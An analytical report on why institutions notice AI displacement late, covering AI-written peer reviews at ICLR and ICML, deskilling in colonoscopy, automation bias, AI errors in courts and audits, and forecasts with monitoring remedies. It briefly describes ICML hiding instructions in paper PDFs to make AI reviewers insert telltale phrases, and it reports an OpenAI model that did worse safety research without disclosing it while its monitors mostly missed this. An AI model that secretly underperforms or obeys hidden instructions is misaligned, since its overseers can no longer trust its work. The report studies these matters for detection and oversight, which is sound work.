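Whether chatbots take clients from professionals depends on what users would have done otherwise, and many would have done nothing. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems.

OpenAI makes a similar case for health, reporting that about seven in ten of its health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. That timing doesn't show whether the conversations replace doctor visits, because someone who asks about a rash at midnight may go to the doctor in the morning or may feel reassured and cancel. The study of young people has the same limit, because it asked whether they used AI for advice, not whether they would otherwise have seen a therapist.

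Appointment figures are unlikely to show soon whether chatbots are replacing therapists. Suppose a town's therapists can see 20 new patients a month and 100 people want a place. If 60 of them turn to chatbots and stop looking, 40 remain, and the therapists are as busy as ever. Their bookings would not fall until more than 80 people had left, and by then chatbots would be handling four-fifths of the town's demand. Any profession with a long waiting list could be equally slow to notice.

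The waiting list would shorten much earlier, but many practices don't keep one, and a shorter list looks like good news. A licensing board also couldn't tell from this whether the people who left were getting sound advice. Boards usually investigate after a complaint against a named practitioner, and people who get their advice from a chatbot have no practitioner to complain about.

Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to decide what was wrong and where to seek help. Working alone, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The chatbot users often left out important details, and the chatbots did not always ask for them. The models date from 2024 and their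 successors are far more capable, so the gap may have narrowed, but testing a chatbot on its own would not show whether it has.

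## Evidence from bodies that check other people's work

An oversight body has complete records that can mislead it, whereas a doctor has no record of the patient who asked a chatbot instead. When a peer reviewer pastes a manuscript into a chatbot and submits the output, the journal receives a review of normal length, on time, under a qualified person's name. Authors still submit papers, and the number of finished reviews stays the same.

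A reviewer who hands a review to AI is also unlikely to mention it. A translator who loses work to a machine has reason to protest, but this reviewer chose the substitute and saved time. Kulveit and colleagues, writing about gradual disempowerment, expect warnings to fade as people leave an institution. In an oversight body, warnings can fade even if everyone stays, because they depended on the reviewers' own judgement, which AI has replaced. The people whose work is under review may still complain, as they did at one conference.

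### Reviews at ICLR

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where volunteers review each paper and a senior researcher, the area chair, weighs their reports. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) posts all its reviews online. In autumn 2025 many authors said they had received AI-written reviews, including one with 40 questions. The computer scientist Graham Neubig offered a bounty to anyone who would measure the problem, and Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, accepted.

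Emi (2025) reported on 18 November, in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, that 15,899 of the reviews were written entirely by AI. More than half of all the reviews showed some AI involvement. ICLR let reviewers use AI to improve their wording if they disclosed it, but a wholly AI-written review probably broke its code of ethics.

Pangram's classifier sorts texts into five grades, from fully human to fully AI-generated. To find its error rate, the company ran it on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed. It labeled none of them fully AI-generated and about 1 in 10,000 heavily AI-edited. Even if it wrongly flagged 1 human review in 10,000, that would be about eight of the 75,800 reviews in 2026.

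Those are the vendor's own figures, so *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) includes an outside check. Pangram had flagged 50 of the 58 reviews that authors had accused of being AI-written. This is fairly weak support, because an author and a detector may react to the same mannerisms.

The larger uncertainty is where polishing a review ends and writing it begins. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a rival detector that also considers what a review claims, on the theory that AI models are more likely than people to make the same points about a paper. The two methods gave very different results for about 600 papers from ICLR 2026.

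| Detector | Fully AI-written | Human-written, AI-polished | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Sem-Detect classifies doubtful reviews as AI-polished. In tests on reviews by AI models that were not in its training data, it caught only about two-thirds of the fully AI-written ones. Correcting for that would raise its estimate of the fully AI-written share from 5% to 7% or 8%. It also misclassified 35% of human reviews as AI-polished. The share of ICLR reviews written entirely by AI is therefore probably between 8% and 24%.

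ICLR responded that it had anticipated the problem and already had rules about it. It also thanked researchers for large-scale analyses that showed things "only visible at scale". The organisers had every review on file and could have run the same test first. In its later retrospective, ICLR (2026) explained that it ran two detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely AI-written, but it did not publish how many there were.

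According to *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026), the share of ICLR reviews that a detector classed as AI-generated rose every year from 2022 to 2025. Outsiders could measure this only because the reviews were public. A journal with private reviews would have to do the counting itself.

### A ban at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran its own test in 2026. Some reviewers could not use AI at all, while others could use it to understand papers and polish their prose but not to judge the papers. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said they would accept either rule.

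The organisers of ICML, a machine learning conference, hid an instruction in the PDF of each paper, invisible to human readers, that told any AI model to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, March 2026) reported that this method caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. ICML rejected 497 papers that some of these reviewers had submitted. The organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000, but they admitted that the method was easy to evade and might catch only the most careless reviewers.

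Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, measured the same ban in two other ways.

| Method | Result under the ban | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | Caught 1.5% of reviews | Misses anyone who rewrites the AI's answer or does not upload the file |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers admitted using AI | Only 1,486 of nearly 20,000 eligible people responded |
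| Pangram, on a sample | 48% of reviews not wholly human-written | May count reviews that AI only polished |

The first row counts proven cases, so a conference that judged compliance by its disciplinary record would have thought almost everyone was obeying the rule.

Kim and colleagues also ran a randomised trial, in which they applied the ban to a random tenth of the papers whose authors accepted either rule. ICML accepted 27.0% of those papers and 26.5% of the rest, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the looser rule were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher.

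The trial does not show that AI makes no difference to decisions, because both groups contained plenty of AI text. Pangram classed 59% of reviews as human-written for the papers moved to the ban and 37% for the others. With a gap of 22 points, the trial would show only about a fifth of any effect AI text had on decisions. The result does show that an organiser who watched acceptance rates and scores would have seen nothing unusual under either rule.

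### Are the reviews any worse?

AI could be the better reviewer, since human reviewers set a low standard. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the researchers had planted, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws.

Google offers authors an AI tool that checks their papers before submission. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026), in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, report that 35.4% of responding ICML authors with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. The responses were voluntary and self-reported, and Google co-wrote the announcement, but the gaps were probably real if authors spent that long fixing them.

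In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite a comparison using 119 *BMJ Open* articles, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did, and one at a cardiology journal, which favoured AI on five of seven criteria.

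Baumann and colleagues object to AI reviews mainly because they resemble one another. They had AI systems review 60 ICLR papers and found that the AI reviews of each paper were more alike than the human reviews of it. Among real ICLR reviews of different papers, the fully AI-written ones were also more alike, but only slightly. In their tests, rewriting a paper with AI, without improving the science, also raised the scores that AI reviewers gave it.

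Similarity between reviews matters because a conference asks several people to review each paper in the hope that one will see what the others miss. Suppose a paper has a serious flaw that each human reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting and an AI model has a 60% chance of spotting. Suppose also that the human reviewers succeed or fail independently, while the model's reviews either all mention the flaw or all miss it.

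| Who writes the four reviews | Chance that at least one finds the flaw |
|---|---|
| Four people | 76% |
| Three people, one AI | 86% |
| Two people, two AI | 80% |
| One person, three AI | 72% |
| Four AI | 60% |

The first AI review helps a lot, but each one after that does harm, even though the model is twice as good as a person. In all five cases the area chair receives four reviews under four different names. Real AI reviews differ somewhat from one another, so the actual loss would be smaller, but a conference can avoid it by openly adding an AI review to the human ones. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence did this for its 2026 conference, where it gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review in addition to the human reviews.

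Any conference could check the quality of its reviews, but checking an AI review takes as much effort as reviewing the paper, a point Emi cites from the economist Alex Imas.

### Masked loss of skill

A body that relies on AI for years may also find that its staff can no longer do the work without it. Doctors have measured this risk most directly in colonoscopy, where they examine the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

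Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, as part of a trial in which it was on some days and off others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier examinations (226 of 795) and 22.4% of the later ones (145 of 648). The confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

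A clinic that left the software on every day could not have seen this decline. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which such software raised detection by 8.1 points. With that much help, doctors whose unaided rate had slipped to 22.4% would have found adenomas in about 30.5% of examinations. The clinic's published rate would have risen by two points while its doctors' unaided rate fell by six. The Polish researchers caught this hidden loss of skill only because the trial kept switching the software off.

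The software may not have caused the fall in detection. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who notes that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 once those with AI are included. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and other changes at the clinics could have contributed. Osmani also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

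By contrast, a Norwegian trial found no significant decline among either less or more experienced doctors after they stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before, 31.5% during and 30.0% after. Less experienced doctors did better while they had the software.

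Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, people search less carefully while they expect help and recover when it ends. But the experienced Norwegian doctors had gained nothing from the software, so they had little reason to rely on it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), another small study, found that doctors who had learned with AI did better later than those who had learned without it.

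There is therefore little evidence of a lasting loss of skill. A temporary loss is plausible, and it would still matter if the software failed. All these doctors already had some skill, but if employers hire fewer juniors, some of the people who later supervise AI may never have done the work unaided.

### Approving a machine's advice

Many organisations let a machine recommend and a person approve. Researchers can test this arrangement by deliberately making some of the machine's recommendations wrong. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms using suggestions from what they presented as an AI system. The suggested grade was wrong for 12 of 40 images. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to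 below 50%.

Training may not solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy were still misled by a language model's mistakes. People can also ignore good advice. In another trial in the same review, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, those without it 74%, and the model alone 92%. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or ones with weak designs.

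The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening with nearly 106,000 women. Radiologists who worked with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. Their reading workload was 44% lower. Unlike peer review, screening also has a count of what it may have missed, which is the number of cancers that appear between screening rounds. The AI group had no more of these than the standard group.

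An approval record alone is weak evidence of a machine's accuracy. Suppose staff at a benefits office review 1,000 machine recommendations a month, 50 of which are wrong. If they overrule only five of those 50, the machine may look 99.5% accurate even though staff missed 45 mistakes. A low overrule rate can mean that the machine is accurate or that staff are inattentive. To tell which, the office would have to slip in cases whose right answers it already knows.

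### Courts, auditors and regulators

In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases spotted invented quotations and other errors. In October the judges told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern had used ChatGPT on one ruling and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, on the other.

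The same month, the accounting firm Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee for a report to the Australian government. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic, had found references in it to works that do not exist and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, and Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model. The report was an assurance review of the system that penalises welfare claimants, so AI had helped write a check on a process that was itself partly automated.

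The public knows about these cases because the errors were easy to prove, since anyone can look up a quotation. A report with real references and poor judgement is much harder to fault, and as language models invent fewer sources, a larger share of the remaining errors will be errors of judgement. Auditors themselves may not be looking. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, found that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how AI and other automated tools affected the quality of their audits. AI companies' own checks can fail too. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this.

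In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), the economist James Broughel doubts that AI will improve public decisions, even when the drafting is flawless. He argues that agencies often publish reasons other than the ones that led to their decisions. AI makes published reasons easier to produce and more polished but does not change officials' incentives, so a government could produce better-looking justifications for the same decisions.

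AI could also make public comments less useful. American agencies must invite comments on a proposed rule and respond to the significant ones. A detailed comment used to require a lot of time or legal fees, so it showed that the sender had something at stake and probably knew the subject. Now that AI can easily produce detailed comments, they no longer show this. If officials respond by discounting all comments, people with real knowledge have less reason to write. Mass-produced comments are an older problem, though. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fabricated. Broughel argues from incentives and does not measure decisions before and after an agency adopted AI, so the argument remains a prediction.

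Nick Caputo, a law scholar whose essay Broughel was answering, replies that Congress, courts and the public could use AI to examine what agencies decide. The withdrawn rulings give this view some support, since people with a stake in the outcome read them closely and caught the errors. But few audits or inspections have an opposing lawyer who checks every line.

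## Which AI displacements are likely to be recognised late

A lawyer who could lose a case over an invented quotation has a reason to check it. Much of the evidence on late recognition concerns whether anyone has that kind of reason, and whether the figures an institution already collects would change if the work moved elsewhere. From these two questions, this report infers which AI displacements are likely to be recognised late. No study has tested this forecast, which draws on findings about banks, shopkeepers and film as well as AI.

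A forecast of late recognition can be tested only if "late" is defined numerically. Recognition is late if the incumbent or regulator has not acknowledged a displacement on record two years after AI took 10% of the function, and early if the acknowledgement came within one year. Anything in between counts neither for nor against the forecast. The 10% threshold is arbitrary, so anyone scoring the forecast should also score it at 25%. If AI never takes 10% of a function, the forecast for that function remains untested.

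### Signs of late and early recognition

Five features of a displacement should make late recognition more likely:

1. The substitute falls outside the category that the institution watches. Truckers filed no returns with the Interstate Commerce Commission until 1935, and shop managers gave other kinds of shop almost the lowest possible rating as competitors.
2. It enters as a tool for the institution's own staff. ICML's hidden instruction to AI models exposed far less banned use than reviewers' anonymous answers suggested.
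3. It cuts entry before it cuts totals. In the American payroll records, young people's employment in exposed occupations fell while total employment grew.
4. It leaves the usual indicators steady or inflates them. Bots raised Wikipedia's count of human readers while the real number was falling.
5. The people who would report the change depend on it. A reviewer who gives a manuscript to a chatbot gets an evening back.

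Four features should make early recognition more likely:

1. There is a named challenger of the same kind, as when Facebook called Libra a currency.
2. The losers are an organised group, like the taxi drivers who blocked streets over Uber.
3. The loss is sudden. Chegg's new customers dried up fast enough for the company to blame ChatGPT within five months.
4. A legal trigger, such as a merger filing or a licence application, obliges an official to look.

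Researchers have measured inflated indicators and falling entry directly, but the point about dependence is mostly argument. Vladimír Šucha, former head of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, makes a good case for it in *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well* (2026). He argues that the manager who automates a team meets a budget target and the executive who approves the change improves the quarter's results, but nobody answers for whether the institution could still work without the system in five years. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) adds that gains in speed and cost can arrive before the loss of capability, so for a time the people in charge see only the gains.

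We can forecast whether a displacement will be recognised late by counting its features associated with late recognition and comparing that count with the number associated with early recognition. This gives every feature the same weight, which is surely wrong, but the evidence doesn't show what the weights should be.

### Three past cases

| Case | Late features | Early features | Forecast | What happened |
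|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kodak | Electronics, not film; film sales held up | None | Late | Forecasters predicted the change in 1978, 24 years before digital cameras matched film |
| Shadow banking | Outside bank rules; banks reported record profits; lenders and politicians gained from it | None | Late | Regulators knew about it for years but misjudged the danger |
| Libra | None | Called a currency; governments stood to lose; partners already under supervision | Early | A finance minister objected the same day |

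The method is right about Libra and wrong about Kodak. It is right about shadow banking only if recognition means seeing the danger as well as the substitute. Kodak employed people to forecast the future of photography as a whole, and the list doesn't include whether an institution has such forecasters. Adding that feature would be easy, but a list that gains an item after every miss will soon fit any set of past cases.

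Even a perfect score on these three cases would have been weak evidence for the method. Tossing a coin to choose between "early" and "late" gets at least two of three right half the time. The features also come partly from these same cases, whose outcomes were already known. Libra differed from the other two in so many ways that nobody can say which difference mattered. A researcher would need about 40 cases, chosen before their outcomes were known, to distinguish a method that is right 70% of the time from a coin toss.

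### The forecast

The figures in the second column are the number of late features against the number of early ones.

| Displacement | Forecast | What should move first | Official figure that will not | Refuted if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement inside oversight bodies | Late (3–0) | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Reviews or audits completed | Most journals and audit regulators in a sample picked beforehand publish the AI share of their checking within two years |
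| Junior training | Late (4–0) | Hires under 26, by occupation | Total headcount | Professional bodies record the loss of training while headcount is still steady |
| Volunteer upkeep of reference works | Late (3–0) | New editors still active after a year | Total edits | The Wikimedia Foundation measures a loss of new editors to AI and says so within two years |
| Advice outside licensing | Late (3–1) | Letters and claims from people with no lawyer | Complaints against licensed practitioners | A licensing board estimates how much advice general chatbots give while its members are still fully booked |
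| Public consultation | Late (2–1) | Number of confirmed, distinct people who respond | Number of responses received | Most large agencies publish confirmed people beside the raw total within two years |
| Mass layoffs at large firms | Early (0–3) | Layoff notices and company announcements | The box for automation on New York's form | AI replaces 1,000 people at one firm and nobody reports it for a year |
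| Driverless taxis | Early (0–3) | Trips that operators report under their permits | Number of licensed taxi drivers | They carry 10% of a city's taxi trips for a year before its regulator says so |
| Private currencies | Early (0–3) | Payments made in the currency | Total bank deposits | One handles 10% of a country's retail payments for a year before the central bank says so |

To score the rows forecast as late, someone independent has to reconstruct when AI reached 10% of a function, which may be impossible when the files are private. An untestable case should not count as a success for the forecast.

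The forecast of late recognition in the row on oversight bodies concerns those that keep their files private, such as most journals, auditors and inspectorates. Britain's largest audit firms fit this description, and in mid-2025 they were not formally monitoring AI's effect on their audits. The forecast has arguably failed once already, since ICLR soon acknowledged its AI-written reviews, but outsiders had counted those reviews in public files.

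Of the displacements likely to be recognised late, the loss of junior training is the firmest forecast. Šucha expects junior posts to go first because AI most easily matches their output, even though people practise judgement and pass it on in those posts. Natali (2025), writing about medicine, distinguishes deskilling, the decline of a skill somebody already has, from upskilling inhibition, a trainee's failure to gain the skill at all. Testing experienced staff can detect deskilling but not upskilling inhibition. A researcher interviewed by Scientific American (2026) worries that future programmers without hands-on experience may not understand the foundations of coding, and has the same worry about accounting and law.

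When AI replaces beginners, the shortage of experienced staff appears only years later. A law firm that halves its intake in 2025 will have its usual number of lawyers with ten years' experience until 2035. However, AI might also teach beginners. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software and 39.5% while they used it. After the clinics took it away, the figure was 36.3%, which looks like partial learning. But once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, it was no different from the starting point.

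In reference works, the loss of editors is likely to be recognised later than the loss of readers, which the Wikimedia Foundation has already acknowledged. Total edits have risen, which obscures the fall in the number of people joining. Registrations are also an unreliable measure, because a program can register. The number of new editors still active a year later is a better measure, because sustained editing is harder to imitate.

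A licensing board cannot see the advice people take from a chatbot, but other public offices receive the resulting complaints. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* describes British public bodies struggling with complaints that AI has made easy to write. Kommersant (2026), a Russian newspaper, reports that a senior Labour Party caseworker told the Guardian that half of the emails the party receives involve AI, up from a trickle in 2024. Researchers at three institutes call this "agentic flooding". The first measurable sign that chatbots are doing a solicitor's work may therefore be a rise in complaints to councils. Councils have no duty to tell the body that licenses solicitors, and probably see the complaints as a workload problem.

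### Public consultation, the weakest of the late forecasts

Consultation scores only two to one, and some of the evidence goes the other way. In 2023 the British government consulted on smoking and youth vaping and got almost 120,000 responses. The health department classed 77% of them as fraudulent and bot-made and excluded them from its analysis, according to *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (Bowthorpe, 2026). That left roughly 28,000, less than a quarter of the raw total. Almost all the bot-made responses opposed restrictions on vapes. The department noticed in time, so this is a case of early recognition.

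It was probably also an easy case, because about 90,000 responses that nearly all take one side are easier to notice than a single fluent letter. Officials have no simple way to tell whether a named person wrote such a letter, approved it or barely read it.

The American record is less encouraging, even without AI. Until September 2026, the comment form on Regulations.gov, the federal consultation site, let one sender state how many people a comment represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public total. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a test in which the count on one proposal rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grant rules when the true figure was a little over 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question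 about two months after Marcum and Haddad reported the fault, though they do not know whether their post caused the change. It took outsiders to test the form, and officials then acted quickly.

Officials may soon read comments with AI as well. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues in favour of this. An AI system would group comments by the issue they raise, treat form letters as a sign of how widely people hold a view rather than as separate evidence, and flag near-identical comments from a single source. Staff would have less to do and might understand the comments better than they do now, when an important rule can draw 700,000 of them. This is plausible, but it would also mean that AI both wrote many of the comments and read them, while the number received stayed as high as ever.

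In the United States, lawsuits might bring this to light. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), on the site of the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that former federal officials warn courts may overturn decisions in which agencies used AI. A company that opposes a rule has good reason to find out how the agency read its comments. If such cases become common, the forecast for American consultation should change from late to early recognition.

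### Why the others should come early

A mass layoff is sudden, the people it affects know they have lost something, and it often triggers a legal notice. People are therefore likely to notice the loss quickly, but the gap between Challenger's tally and New York's blank forms suggests they will keep arguing about how much of it AI explains.

Driverless taxis look like taxis, carry a brand name and compete with drivers who already have associations. In California they also need permits, and operators have to report their trips. The state suspended the permits of one operator, Cruise, in October 2023, about three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Because the suspension was a reaction to an accident, it shows only that officials were watching. The number of licensed drivers will be a late sign of displacement because a driver can keep a licence while earning less from it.

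The table includes private currencies as a comparison, because central banks guard the function they would take over. They are not an AI displacement. Tether is a precedent that counts against the forecast, and if the forecast fails on currencies, it will most likely be over another token that no famous company launched.

### Measuring functions instead of organisations

The best-developed remedy comes from finance. After the 2008 crisis, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) began a yearly survey of lending outside the banks, using a framework it published in 2011. The fifteenth report, *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025), covers 29 jurisdictions that account for over 90% of the world's GDP.

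For the survey, authorities first add up the assets of every financial institution that is not a bank, a central bank or a public body. In 2024 these institutions held 51% of the world's financial assets. The authorities then pick out those that perform any of five bank-like functions. These include pooling money that investors can withdraw at short notice, as money market funds do, and lending that depends on short-term borrowing, as many finance companies do. This narrower group held $76.3 trillion, about 15% of all financial assets. Because firms are classified by what they do and not by their legal form, a new kind of firm can be counted once somebody notices its function, even if no law names it yet.

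The same document shows the drawbacks of counting by function. It classifies firms as if none of their safeguards worked, which the FSB acknowledges may overstate the risk. The 29 jurisdictions also had no standard definition of private credit (broadly, lending by funds and other non-banks directly to companies), so they had to identify the lenders from proxies and market intelligence. In its press release, the FSB (2025) called the limitations of the data severe. Counting by function makes the problem of definition easier to handle, but somebody still has to define the function, and a new activity can fall between two definitions as easily as between two laws.

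The equivalent for AI would be to ask people where they last got legal advice, or employers how many people they hired by age and occupation. Such surveys cost money every year and are dull when nothing changes. They would also have to start before the displacement does, since a survey that begins in 2028 has no baseline for measuring earlier changes.

The EU's AI Act assesses systems one at a time, which Šucha (2026) compares to testing each source of a pollutant separately without measuring the total load. Šucha argues that systems which look low-risk individually may together reshape how people act and how society functions. Inspectors who assess single systems would have no reason to consider this combined effect.

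### Testing staff without AI

Surveys of customers will not help where the substitute is a tool on a colleague's screen. The direct method is to take the tool away now and then and see how well people work without it. Airlines already keep pilots flying by hand for this reason. Sánchez ends a review of AI in diagnosis by asking for doctors' performance to be measured both with and without assistance. The review also gives a reason to test the tool itself. Hospitals were already using a system for predicting sepsis when outsiders checked it and found that it scored only 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

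Tests of this kind take many examinations and a long time to do properly. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 4,128 examinations to detect a change of five percentage points, and the trial took more than three and a half years. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer after the software had gone, too few to assess them individually. Even 100 examinations by a doctor who finds growths in 30% of patients leave a margin of error of about nine points either way, wider than the six-point fall that caused alarm in Poland. A hospital could therefore learn whether its doctors as a group are slipping, but it would be wrong to judge one doctor on such a test.

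Testing doctors without the software may also harm patients. If the software caused the whole difference among the less experienced Norwegian doctors, then for every 100 patients they examine without it, they will miss growths in about eight that they would otherwise have found. Using recorded cases with known answers avoids this harm but makes the test less realistic. Staff also try harder when they know someone is watching, so unannounced planted cases are better where they are ethical.

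### The dependency index

Šucha proposes that institutions run such tests regularly and track a dependency index, the gap between what their people achieve with AI and what they achieve without it. Šucha also proposes a deliberate boundary between tasks that AI may take over and judgement it must never quietly replace. Screening sources for a scientific adviser would be a task AI may take over. Drafting the options for a minister would count as judgement, because the wording of the options limits what the minister will consider and nothing later shows whether it was right.

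The index is a good idea, but it has a flaw that is easy to miss. Suppose an office scores its staff out of 100 on the same set of cases each year.

| | With AI | Without AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 84 | 80 | 4 |
| Second year, if staff lose skill | 84 | 72 | 12 |
| Second year, if the AI improves | 92 | 80 | 12 |

The gap between an institution's scores with and without AI can triple because its score without AI has fallen, which is a problem, or because it has bought better software. AI systems are improving fast, so a published gap would rise almost everywhere, and managers would soon learn to ignore it. Institutions should watch the score without AI, and any that report the gap should report that score beside it.

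An average would also hide missing people, because an office's unaided score could go up if it stopped hiring juniors and kept its veterans. The index needs to break scores down by years of experience and show the number of people in each group.

The test would also take time, though the amount looks manageable. Šucha cites a British trial with 20,000 civil servants in which an AI assistant saved each of them about 26 minutes a day, or close to two weeks a year. Four days of unaided work a year would take about two-fifths of that. Getting departments to do it is harder. The manager who made the saving would have to give up part of it for a test that could only embarrass the department, so the instruction probably has to come from an auditor or a parliament.

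The index might also find nothing for years, which is a reason to start with a few institutions where failure would be serious. The colonoscopy studies offer little evidence of lasting loss, although Šucha writes as if erosion were certain.

### Watching rivals' rivals

A less demanding option is for companies to follow third-degree rivals as well as the firms they already know. When Downing and colleagues mapped the network of competitors around Qualtrics, they found 168 members within two degrees of separation and 532 within three. Adding the third degree in that case would more than triple the number of firms to watch.

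Most of the alarms a company gets from monitoring indirect competitors will be false. Suppose it follows 500 of them, 1% become direct competitors in a year, and its analysts catch 80% of those but also wrongly flag 5% of the rest. They will raise about 29 alarms, of which four will be right. Downing and colleagues could not say how long an indirect competitor takes to become a direct one, so even a correct alarm might be years early.

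Tracking rivals suits a newspaper or a software firm, whose users can leave for somebody else's product. It would not help with most of the displacements in the forecast, however good the analysts were, because there is no rival to track. This is true of a journal whose reviewers use chatbots and of a profession that has stopped training beginners.

### How costly are false alarms?

Institutions often hesitate to act on early signs because they fear overreacting. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 health and environmental cases that critics had called needless regulation. About a third turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled. Only four were false alarms: swine flu in the United States in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize.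 Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and the fear of them misplaced.

That goes further than their evidence. Four of the critics' 88 complaints held up, but that doesn't measure the share of warnings that prove false. A case also counted only if it had led to regulation and there was high confidence that the risk had never existed, so alarms that led to no rule were excluded. Anyone tracking substitutes would have to deal with those alarms as well. Mistakes can also be serious, as when the 1976 swine flu campaign caused some deaths.

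The sensible response to a weak signal of displacement is usually to count something, which is cheap. If a survey costs £100,000 and finding a real displacement in time would save £5 million, the survey pays for itself if the chance of a displacement is above 2%. If finding it in time would save only half as much, the chance has to be above 4%. A mistaken ban or licensing scheme costs far more, so these measures should need much stronger evidence.
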